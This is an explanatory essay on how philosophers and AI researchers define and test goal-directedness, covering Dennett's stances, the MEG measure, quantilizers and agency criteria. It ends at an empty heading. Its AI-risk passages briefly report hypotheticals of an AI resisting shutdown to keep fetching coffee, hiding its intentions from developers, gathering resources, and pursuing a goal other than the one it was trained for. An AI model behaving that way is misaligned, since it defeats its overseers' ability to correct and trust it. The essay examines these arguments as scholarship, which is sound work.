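# Test cases and requirements for definitions of goal-directedness

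## What is a definition of goal-directedness for, and how are definitions tested?

Goal-directedness is the property of a system whose behaviour aims at some outcome. Almost everyone agrees that a falcon chasing prey has it. Wherever the falcon starts in a field, it heads for any prey nearby, and it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses the falcon to introduce two features that many philosophers have treated as the marks of a goal: plasticity, which is reaching an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence, which is compensating for disturbances on the way. A stone lying on the ground shows neither feature, and hardly anyone thinks it has the goal of staying where it is.

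A thermostat is a less clear case. It turns the heating on when a room cools and off when the room warms, which keeps the temperature steady even when a window is open or the night is cold. Tugby, in his short book on teleology (the study of purposes), writes that the thermostats in his home are "arguably" goal-directed systems. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that scientists who study animal behaviour often reserve the term for behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal, which excludes even an insect flying towards a light.

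### Why anyone wants a definition

Biologists say that the goal of a salmon's homing behaviour is to reach the stream where it hatched. Okasha asks whether statements like this are literally true or are useful fictions that help researchers form hypotheses. They might instead reflect a human habit of seeing purposes everywhere, in which case science should drop them. A definition could help answer this question, because if falcons, kidneys and developing embryos share some objective property that stones lack, statements about their goals can be literally true. A definition in ordinary causal terms would also remove the old worry that a goal, which lies in the future, would have to cause behaviour in the present.

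People who write about risks from AI want a definition for another reason. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes an argument that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) describes an argument for worrying about such systems: a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, it will end up working against people. This argument depends on predicting behaviour in situations that nobody has yet observed. For example, a machine with the goal of fetching coffee would resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

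Shah acknowledged in the same essay that "it's not clear exactly what we mean by goal-directed behavior", and elsewhere in the series he said that he had left the category to "fuzzy intuitions". He also explained that this matters because "it pursues a goal" can mean two things. An observer may know so little about a system that a goal is the best available model, or may be claiming that the goal model predicts the system's behaviour in new situations with high accuracy. Only an accurate model gives much reason to trust forecasts about extreme scenarios.

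Biologists therefore need a concept that covers a kidney as well as a falcon, while safety researchers need one that picks out systems likely to resist correction. Some of the disagreement about thermostats comes from this difference in purpose.

### Utility functions, policies and two kinds of definition

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or its right with equal probability. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Here it gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A policy specifies what a system does in every situation it can meet. For example, the mouse's policy might be to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on.

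A behavioural definition depends only on what a system does or would do. Under such a definition, the mouse has the goal of getting cheese if its policy reliably leads it to the cheese. A mechanistic definition depends on how the system works inside, and might require that the mouse's brain compare possible routes before it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use this distinction to sort current AI research. Their mechanistic example is work by Xu and Rivera, who train classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model is goal-directed.

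What makes something goal-directed is a separate matter from how an observer can tell. In the biologist Ernst Mayr's mechanistic account, an evolved internal program guides every goal-directed process. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha finds this objection unconvincing, because behaviour can be the evidence for a goal even if the goal consists in an internal state.

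The psychologist Anthony Dickinson counts a rat's lever-pressing as habit if the rat keeps pressing for a reward after experimenters have made that reward unattractive to it. The test uses behaviour to check for an internal representation of the outcome's value.

### Dennett's three stances

Many behavioural definitions go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered someone who plays against a chess computer and tries to predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies for doing this, which he called stances.

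- **The physical stance.** The player applies the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state, and traces the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be a "herculean" labour. It suits simpler objects. The forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, whose path follows from gravity and friction.
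- **The design stance.** The player ignores what the machine consists of and relies on how it is supposed to work. Anyone who knows the program can follow its instructions to the next move, provided that nothing breaks down. Predicting that a match will light when someone strikes it takes the same stance.
- **The intentional stance.** The player treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He works out the best move, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information that the machine has, and expects the machine to make it.

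By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to use the intentional stance. This stance assumes that the machine's design is optimal, so it misleads wherever the design has a flaw.

For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain or predict its behaviour. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. He considered the choice of stance practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

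One can define goal-directedness by saying that a system has a goal to the extent that the intentional stance helps to predict it. This definition needs a standard of comparison. One candidate is a device description, which maps the system's inputs directly to outputs without mentioning a goal, such as "below 19 degrees, switch on". Another is pure chance, which MacDermott and colleagues chose for their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

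MEG expresses how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. The calculation does not assume that the system is any good at pursuing it. For every level of success that a system could attain, it includes a model policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. It then takes the model that best predicts the observed behaviour. For the mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. For a coin toss the figure is −0.69, and so the mouse scores

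−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. The score only compares the mouse's behavior with chance, so a high score does not show that a goal predicts the behavior better than a mechanical rule would.

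### Function, optimization and agency

Three neighbouring concepts are easy to confuse with goal-directedness. The oldest confusion is with biological function. Any trait can have a function, but only activities, processes and behaviours, or the organisms that carry them out, can have goals. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light would show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright took its function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology, since the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but he accepts Wright's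 main point that the plankton respond to light, while natural selection favoured the behaviour for something correlated with light.

He is less sure about another possibility Wright raised, that a function may be a later consequence of the goal. If reaching the goal brings about the useful consequence, then reaching the goal is useful too, and which link in the causal chain we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

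Some philosophers explain functions in terms of goals. On this view, which Tugby attributes to Nagel among others, shivering has a function because it contributes to the body's goal of staying at 37°C. This view needs a definition of goal-directedness that doesn't mention functions, because otherwise it would be circular.

Optimization has at least two meanings in writing about AI. Often it means searching through options and picking the best by some measure. Shah argues that such search usually produces goal-directed behaviour but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Many people pursue goals without using a fixed goal built into their brains to choose actions. An agent that searches for actions beginning with the letter A has no goal in the sense that matters for AI risk.

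The AI researcher Alex Flint uses "optimizing system" for the broader class of systems that move from many starting states to a small set of target states despite disturbance. A growing tree fits this description, and so does a computer procedure that converges on the square root of 2, though few people would say that the calculation wants anything. Conversely, a clumsy predator that seldom catches its prey has a goal but does not fit the description, because it does not reliably bring about the target state.

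Agency is usually a broader concept than goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues treat the pursuit of goals as one critical aspect of agency. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, lists goal-directed behaviour as one of several dimensions and divides it into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. But some goal-directed processes don't seem to involve agency. The regulation of water in human blood is a textbook example of a goal-directed process, yet people don't normally call a kidney an agent.

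### How a definition passes or fails

People test definitions in two ways. The first is to compare what a definition implies about a particular system, called a test case, with a considered judgement about that system. Bedau begins *Goal-directed systems and the good* with two such cases. He thinks anyone can tell that a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and that a pendulum returning to rest is not. Okasha says that Mayr and Nagel both treated such judgements as the data for their theories, but he doubts that the judgements should have this status.

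People also test definitions against general requirements, or desiderata. MacDermott and colleagues prove, for instance, that rescaling the utility function does not change a system's MEG score, and that no system scores above zero for a utility function it cannot affect. A 2021 literature review drew five broader tests from earlier writing.

A definition can be too broad, such as one that calls a system goal-directed whenever its behaviour maximizes some utility function. Shah's counterexample is a robot that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that this robot maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its twitching and 0 to everything else. One can write a similar function for any system, so the definition would count every system as goal-directed.

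A definition can also be too narrow. One that requires persistence excludes much human behavior, since people often try something once, fail, and switch to a different goal.

A condition can be both too broad and too narrow. Bedau considers the proposal that a goal-directed system must contain at least two independent but coordinated forces that restore it to its goal state. This is meant to exclude a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, which gravity and magnetism pull back to rest without any coordination. Bedau finds that certain complicated systems that merely settle into equilibrium still meet the condition, but the kidneys and muscles that keep the blood at about 90% water fail it. Each responds separately to the water in the blood, and they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

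Finally, a definition can fail to give a verdict. Rajcic and Søgaard put a second mouse in the grid and let the two compete for the cheese, so that each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The causal model behind MEG then contains a loop, so its probabilities can't be broken into separate factors in the usual way, and they conclude that the calculation becomes intractable. Definitions that compare explanations can end in a tie when the system is very simple. The forum post *Goal-directedness* remarks that saying a ball "wants" to accelerate towards the ground is about as simple as describing its fall. An intermediate score, like the mouse's 0.19, still counts as a verdict for anyone who accepts that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

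The table below lists the standard cases with the verdict that most writers expect a good definition to give.

| Test case | Verdict usually expected | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Stone lying on the ground | No goal | If some utility function fits any behaviour, what excludes the stone? |
| Ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl | No goal | What does a goal require beyond plasticity and persistence? |
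| Bottle cap | No goal, though it has a function | Is securing an outcome the same as pursuing it? |
| Thermostat | Disputed | Is feedback enough for a goal? |
| Lookup table that plays a game perfectly | No goal | Can two systems make the same moves and differ in their goals? |
| Chess engine | Goal of winning | Does the goal depend on the moves or on the search behind them? |
| Evolution by natural selection | No goal, though organisms have goals | Can a process produce well-adapted results without aiming at them? |
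| Salmon whose home stream has dried up | Goal of reaching the stream | What fixes the goal of a system that never reaches it? |
| Person with inconsistent aims | Has goals | How much consistency does having a goal require? |

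## What do published reviews require of a definition?

A single test case can show that a definition is wrong, but it gives little idea of what a better one would look like, so people turn to lists of general requirements. The list that bears most directly on goal-directedness comes from the 2021 literature review. The reviewers read AI alignment researchers alongside Dennett, psychologists and neuroscientists, identified five recurring topics, and wrote a test for each. They wanted anyone who proposes a definition to address all five, though they did not claim that every test states a truth about goals. They also left open whether goal-directedness is a quantity, like mass, or a looser ordering in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked.

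### Five tests drawn from earlier writing

To pass the test for goals, a definition must either let only some utility functions count as goals or describe goals in another way, such as through the concepts that the system itself uses. If every utility function counted as a goal, even Shah's twitching robot would have one. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face the same difficulty. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

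Several proposals would narrow the set of utility functions. Shah expected that a utility function simple enough to write explicitly into a program would usually produce goal-directed behaviour. Another proposal counts only classes of functions for which the system's available actions systematically affect its expected utility. This excludes a system that starts with maximum utility and cannot lose it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo would drop utility functions over states of the world and describe goals in the system's own concepts, which requires finding those concepts inside it.

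Requiring the goal to be simple does not solve the problem on its own. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 degrees. The goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees" is very simple and fits that output perfectly. To exclude the broken thermostat, a definition needs a way to compare the goal with other explanations of the output.

The explainability test supplies this comparison. A definition should come with a way to explain systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the more precisely and economically this explanation should predict its behaviour, compared with a purely mechanical one. The physicist Max Tegmark similarly defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour more easily explained by its effects than by its cause. When a footballer scores, the simplest explanation of her behaviour is that she wants her team to score, whereas Newton's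 laws most simply explain the ball's flight. For the broken thermostat, "it always outputs 20" is at least as simple as any goal, so explaining it by a goal has no advantage.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this comparison into a calculation. They computed the probability that each path through a small simulated environment came from a "device", as in a device description, or from an "agent", which learns and pursues a reward. They gave simpler candidates a higher prior probability. The calculation attributed a path that ran in circles to a device and a path straight to one zone to an agent, while other paths fell in between.

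Shah doubted that this test helps with AI risk, although he thought it captured what people mean by a goal. He also expected that people who build an AI system would usually know enough about it to predict its behavior better than they could by assuming it has a goal. Treating a chess program as wanting to win helps a stranger a great deal in predicting its moves, but may help its programmer less. Unless a definition specifies which mechanical account to compare with the goal-based one, the same program will be more goal-directed for one observer than for another.

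Generalization, or adapting behaviour to changes in the environment, should also increase with goal-directedness. The reasoning comes partly from decades of psychological research on habit. Habits are automatic and take little thought, but unlike deliberate, goal-directed control, they do not adjust when circumstances change. Dickinson's rats fail this test if they keep pressing the lever for a spoiled reward. Passing does not show that a system has the intended goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that an AI system could adapt well to new circumstances while pursuing a different goal from the one its developers trained it for.

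The far-sightedness test requires that more goal-directed systems have longer-term goals. Ngo, for instance, looks for plans that account for effects over large distances and long periods. The concern is that a system has little reason to gather resources, or to hide its intentions from its developers, unless it cares about more than the immediate results of its actions. Alignment researchers have proposed "act-based" agents, which try to satisfy only their supervisor's short-term preferences, as a less goal-directed alternative. If the supervisor wants a flight, such an agent books it and has no reason to secure control over next year's travel budget.

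The timescale test is specific to AI alignment. Dennett and the neuroscientists give timescale no special importance, and Dennett can still count a creature that looks only one step ahead as an intentional system. Generalization has the widest support. The reviewers found nobody who denied that it accompanies goal-directedness, at least in systems with some competence. They also found no serious defence of treating every utility function as a goal. Explainability belongs mainly with behavioural definitions, though a mechanistic definition can also satisfy it, since knowing that a system searches over plans helps to predict what it will do.

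### Success and efficiency

The remaining test concerns competence, which the reviewers divided into ideal accomplishment and efficiency. Ideal accomplishment is how far a system can get towards its goal, and efficiency is how fast it gets there. In chess, ideal accomplishment is the ability to win, perhaps against a range of opponents, while efficiency shows in the number of moves and how close the games were. To pass the test, a definition should make ideal accomplishment matter only up to a minimum, while efficiency should increase with goal-directedness.

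Behavioural definitions require a minimum of competence, because a hopelessly inept system would never reveal its goal. Mechanistic definitions don't, because they can identify a goal from the system's internals. Above that minimum, a poor chess player wants to win as much as a good one does, and Dennett would attribute the difference between them to their beliefs about the position. Efficiency, however, affects how well the intentional stance predicts a system, because the stance assumes rationality. The more directly the system moves towards its goal, given its beliefs, the better the prediction.

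A measure from robot navigation, which *Defining AI Agents* includes among its benchmarks, helps to separate the two. It averages over N attempts to reach a destination:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 if the robot arrives on attempt i and 0 if it does not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. Suppose one robot always arrives but takes routes twice as long as necessary, while another arrives half the time, always by the shortest route. Both score 0.5. The competence test would rank the second robot as more goal-directed, provided that arriving half the time meets the minimum. That ranking is open to doubt, because the robot that always arrives seems at least as goal-directed, even though it takes longer routes.

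One remedy is to judge a system's efficiency relative to its abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard insist on distinguishing between having a goal and having the capacity to reach it, and they describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that does this. The experimenters estimate a system's abilities in controlled settings, compute the best behaviour those abilities allow, and then compare it with what the system does. If the wandering robot has no map and searches as well as any robot without a map could, its long routes do not count against it.

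### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer, a kind of system that casts doubt on the link with efficiency. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

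Leaving aside an action that falls on the borderline, the probability that the quantilizer takes action a is

Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

A q-quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as γ to take any given action. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on γ. Suppose that the plan that would produce the most paperclips would also ruin a town, and that people running a factory would choose it one time in a million. A maximizer that could choose this plan would always do so, but a 0.1-quantilizer would choose it at most one time in 100,000.

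The reviewers read the quantilizer as an attempt to lower efficiency while preserving ideal accomplishment. A quantilizer that still runs a successful paperclip factory seems to have the goal of making paperclips, even though it regularly passes over better ways to make them. Efficiency might then be part of what makes pursuing a goal dangerous, rather than part of having a goal.

A good reply is that ranking quantilizers by efficiency also ranks them by how far the utility function guides what they do, which is roughly what one would want from a measure of goal-directedness. When q is 1, the quantilizer copies γ and its utility function has no influence. As q shrinks, the utility function has more influence, and the system approaches a maximizer restricted to the actions that γ permits. A quantilizer that copies skilled factory managers would make plenty of paperclips even with q at 1, but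 Shah holds that a system which shows purposeful behaviour only by following another agent is not itself goal-directed.

Plain satisficing, or accepting any action that is good enough, is harder for the efficiency test to handle. A system that settles for making a thousand paperclips a day is inefficient if its goal is to make as many as possible, but it may be fully efficient if its goal is to make at least a thousand a day. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this problem of granularity with the example of a tennis player, who may aim to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. The test has no definite answer until the definition settles which of these is the goal, so it depends on the restriction on goals.

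### Requirements for agents

Goals also appear in lists of what makes something an agent. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), most of the many definitions that appeared in the 1990s shared a core of autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, awareness of state and reactivity to the environment. Some added mobility, benevolence, rationality or never knowingly giving false information. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) cites an exception from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders, who require interactivity, autonomy and adaptability but not goals.

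*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency, and several later writers build on them. One is individuality, which requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it continually produces its own membrane.

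Their second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. It took them several attempts to make this precise. They could not require the system to supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor could they rely on statistical measures of influence, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way. They settled on modulation, which they express in three equations:

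dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third is asymmetric because, for a period T, the agent's state changes some of the conditions. For example, a diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeler often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

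The last condition, normativity, is that the interaction can succeed or fail by a norm that the system itself generates. Their example of a movement that doesn't meet this condition is the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease. The first two conditions hold, because the person is an individual and her own body produces the movement, but the tremor cannot succeed or fail by any norm of hers. Shivering looks much the same from outside, but it responds to cold and fails if the body does not warm up. Even so, Barandiaran and colleagues might hesitate to call shivering an action, because they leave open how to treat reflexes that operate independently of the rest of the organism.

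They also describe a kitten being warmed by its mother. The warming serves the kitten's own need, so it meets the normativity condition, but the mother brings it about. In their comparison, only a bacterium that swims towards food, guided by its own metabolism, meets all three conditions.

The 2021 tests would also exclude the tremor, but for a different reason, namely that a goal does not help to predict it. The two approaches could give different results if some goal happened to predict a tremor very well. A purely behavioural definition would then have to count it as goal-directed, while Barandiaran and colleagues would still ask whether the movement was regulating anything for the person.

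The pursuit of goals has proved the hardest part of such a list to define mathematically. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) takes from the 2009 list the idea that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. It defines entities within simple mathematical universes that evolve step by step according to fixed probabilities. An entity is a pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. A soap bubble is an entity in this sense, but not an agent. Biehl also defines action and perception for entities, but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined.

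Lists can also use the same word for different requirements. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough for agency, and they propose intentionality, rationality and explainability instead. They call an action explainable if an observer can trace it back to the internal states that caused it. The 2021 explainability test requires only that a goal predict better than a mechanical account does. An opaque game-playing program that reliably wins could pass the 2021 test but fail theirs.

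### Does a goal set from outside count?

The sharpest disagreement is about systems whose goals come from somebody else. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimizes a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) interprets their normativity condition as requiring a system to determine its own goals or norms. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) similarly distinguishes an organism, whose parts maintain the whole that keeps them working, from a hammer or thermostat, whose function comes from a user or designer.

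Companies that sell AI agents assume the opposite. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", under which agents normally get their goals from users. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements for agency: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a way of weighing what matters in the situation. He classes an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a revocable mandate over it, even if its goals originally came from outside. Wilson and colleagues take a middle position, holding that an action on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous.

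| List | Main requirements | Can a goal from outside count? |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Individuality, interactional asymmetry, normativity | Only if the system makes it its own |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson | Separate conditions for autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness | Not as an organism's own purpose |
| Abel and colleagues | Boundary, source of action, goal, adaptivity | Yes, if the observer's chosen standard allows it |
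| Wilson and colleagues | Intentionality, rationality, explainability | Yes, but with reduced autonomy |
| Ferreira | Perception, intent, weighing of what matters, constraint, feedback | Yes |
| *Defining AI Agents* | Environmental interaction, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence | Yes |

Separating a goal's origin from its present role resolves part of the conflict. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that people take norms from their society, as long as the individual internalizes them and is affected in some way by success or failure. They would therefore object to an ordinary chess program because nothing in its own continued activity depends on whether it wins, not because programmers gave it the goal of winning. Neither Ferreira's minimum nor the five tests of 2021 require that kind of dependence. The condition is unnecessary for predicting what a program will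 do, but it is needed to know whether an outcome is good or bad for the program.

This also weakens López-Díaz and Gershenson's criticism. They cite Barandiaran and colleagues as an example of identifying agency with robust goal-seeking, and object that a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat would then qualify. A thermostat whose owner chooses its setting already fails the normativity condition. A flame is harder to exclude because it keeps itself going, so one has to argue that it never modulates its exchange with its surroundings.

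Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on the observer. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the environment. Whether something is the source of its action depends on which causal variables a model contains, and whether it adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. They conclude that each choice is arbitrary, and so agency exists only relative to a frame of reference. Their examples show that several choices are reasonable, but not that there is no reason to prefer one. They suggest that predictive power might be such a reason, and leave open which principles for choosing are defensible.

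### Can one definition satisfy all five tests?

The bacterium swimming towards food is flexible but short-sighted. It can find its way up a chemical gradient wherever the source lies, but Barandiaran and colleagues note that it registers only a sequence of changes in concentration and has no sense of where it is in space. A forest-management program could instead be far-sighted but rigid, if it searched for the best thirty-year plan, chose one for its distant consequences, and carried it out without ever checking on the trees.

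Ranking the bacterium as more goal-directed than the planner fails the far-sightedness test, because goal-directedness increases while the timescale shrinks, and ranking the planner higher fails the generalization test. A tie does not solve the problem. Suppose a modified bacterium copes with more kinds of surroundings than the original and acts for slightly later results. It should rank above the original, and therefore above the planner that tied with the original, even though its timescale is far shorter than the planner's.

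No single scale can therefore satisfy both tests across all systems. The tests are compatible if each applies only when other things are equal. Far-sightedness would then rank two equally flexible planners but would not apply to the bacterium. The tests are also compatible if some systems have no ranking, which the reviewers allowed for. A simpler option for a biologist is to drop far-sightedness. Anyone who wants a single number must decide how to weigh flexibility against far-sightedness, which the tests don't specify.

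Efficiency and generalization can also conflict. In a familiar maze, a rat running from habit may reach the food sooner than one that stops to consider its route, but the second rat will do better when someone moves a wall. To rank the second rat higher, a definition has to measure efficiency across altered mazes too. The efficiency test then partly repeats the generalization test.

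## Why does a rock not count as pursuing a goal?

The definition that counts a system as goal-directed if it maximizes some utility function is too broad, but a theorem makes it appealing. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if to maximize the expected value of a utility function. One axiom, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. People who violate it can lose money through a series of trades that they accept willingly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, argued on these grounds that sufficiently optimized agents will look like maximizers of expected utility. That makes it easy to conclude that having a goal means maximizing something.

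A rock lying in a field meets this definition because its behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which the rock stays where it is and 0 to every other history. The same construction produces a utility function for Shah's twitching robot.

The theorem starts from preferences between gambles over a fixed list of outcomes, and those preferences can violate its axioms, so the theorem itself is not trivial. But an observer who only watches a system sees a single history, and can always say that the system prefers this history to all the others without violating transitivity.

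Shah also gives a version for systems that respond to their circumstances. After any history, the utility function gives 1 point for the action the system's policy would take and 0 for any other. But suppose a robot's policy is to walk off a cliff at the third step. A maximizer of this function would instead deviate from the policy once, survive, and collect points for many more steps. The robot's own policy becomes the best one again if the first deviation forfeits all later points.

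*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy in any Markov decision process is optimal for some reward function. A Markov decision process is a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. If a policy is deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in the same state, some reward function makes it the only optimal policy.

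Requiring that a system's behaviour be the only way to maximize some function does not exclude a rock. The requirement does rule out a function that values everything equally, since any behaviour would maximize it. But *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs exactly when it is deterministic. Any deterministic system can be interpreted as believing that it will lose all hope of success unless it acts precisely as it does. A rock therefore meets the requirement, while a mouse that heads for the cheese four times out of five does not, because its behaviour is not deterministic.

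McGregor and his co-authors do not think that such attributions explain much. They suspect that it is "rarely if ever" fruitful to explain a real agent by a belief of this kind, and they list the lack of any way to rank attributions as a limitation of their framework. Abel and colleagues similarly note that one can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A definition needs some further principle to dismiss these goals.

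### Requiring a simple goal

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument, but proposes asking whether maximizing a utility function is the simplest explanation of what a system does.

Suppose a system has two possible actions at each of ten steps. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, so a utility function that singles out one of them takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to write down. Listing the ten actions, at one bit each, also takes 10 bits. The utility function is no shorter than the list, and describing the behaviour with it also requires an instruction to maximize it. A rock's behaviour has a much shorter description, "stay ten times", but the utility function becomes shorter by the same amount, because it only has to reward staying ten times.

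Suppose a mouse enters a maze where each route has ten two-way forks, and the cheese may be at any of the 1,024 ends. A table of the mouse's route for every position of the cheese takes 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits. A description based on the goal, "take the turns that lead to the cheese", is far shorter, even with a program for working out the route. However, a mechanical rule such as "follow the smell" might be just as short.

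This reply works less well if the alternatives include every possible description. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how to infer what people want from what they do, when people may be bad at getting it. They split a person's policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. Many pairs produce the same policy, including these:

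- a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for any other;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards multiplied by −1.

None of these three pairs is a sensible account of what the person wants, yet all are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that produces π must contain enough information to specify π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π, and these three are only slightly longer than that. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that makes any chosen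 pair short.

No account of a rock is simpler than "it wants nothing and lies still", and that account is correct. But an account of a person that gives her no goals and only states what she does is about as simple as the true one. A rule that attributes a goal only when the goal-based description is simpler than every other would therefore deny goals to people as well as rocks. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need additional assumptions to infer goals, and that behaviour cannot supply them. A definition of goal-directedness based on simplicity should specify which other descriptions the goal-based one has to be simpler than.

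### Requiring a goal inside the system

Perhaps a utility function should count only if the system contains it and uses it to choose. A rock fails this requirement because it neither stores nor uses a utility function. Shah's construction also fails, because its utility function exists only in the observer's description of the rock.

However, Shah's agent that picks actions starting with the letter A passes, because it chooses by an explicit criterion. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah wrote that something like "human well-being" should count as a goal, while picking actions that start with A, or following one particular policy, should not. He said he did not know how to make this distinction in theory.

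One reader suggested in reply that the criterion must not depend on how the system represents its options. If a programmer renames "advance" as "move forward", the letter-A agent chooses something else, even though the action has the same effects. The reader's other example was a program that runs a search for some random objective, stops when a certain number appears in its memory, and outputs whatever plan it was considering. The suggestion rules out both the agent and the program, but it still allows goals that concern letters. Someone who needs a word beginning with A for a crossword cares about what goes into the puzzle, whatever labels her brain uses.

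The ban on labels does not exclude the rock, because a rock's position is a fact about the world. The requirement of an internal goal therefore has to exclude it, but that requirement also excludes cases that should count. Shah doubted that people have a goal built into their brains. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse.

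Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance, which they interpret as a sign that goals have no unique internal encoding. The experiment is weak evidence for that, since these networks only sorted points into two groups, and few people would say they had goals.

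### Restricting what a goal can be about

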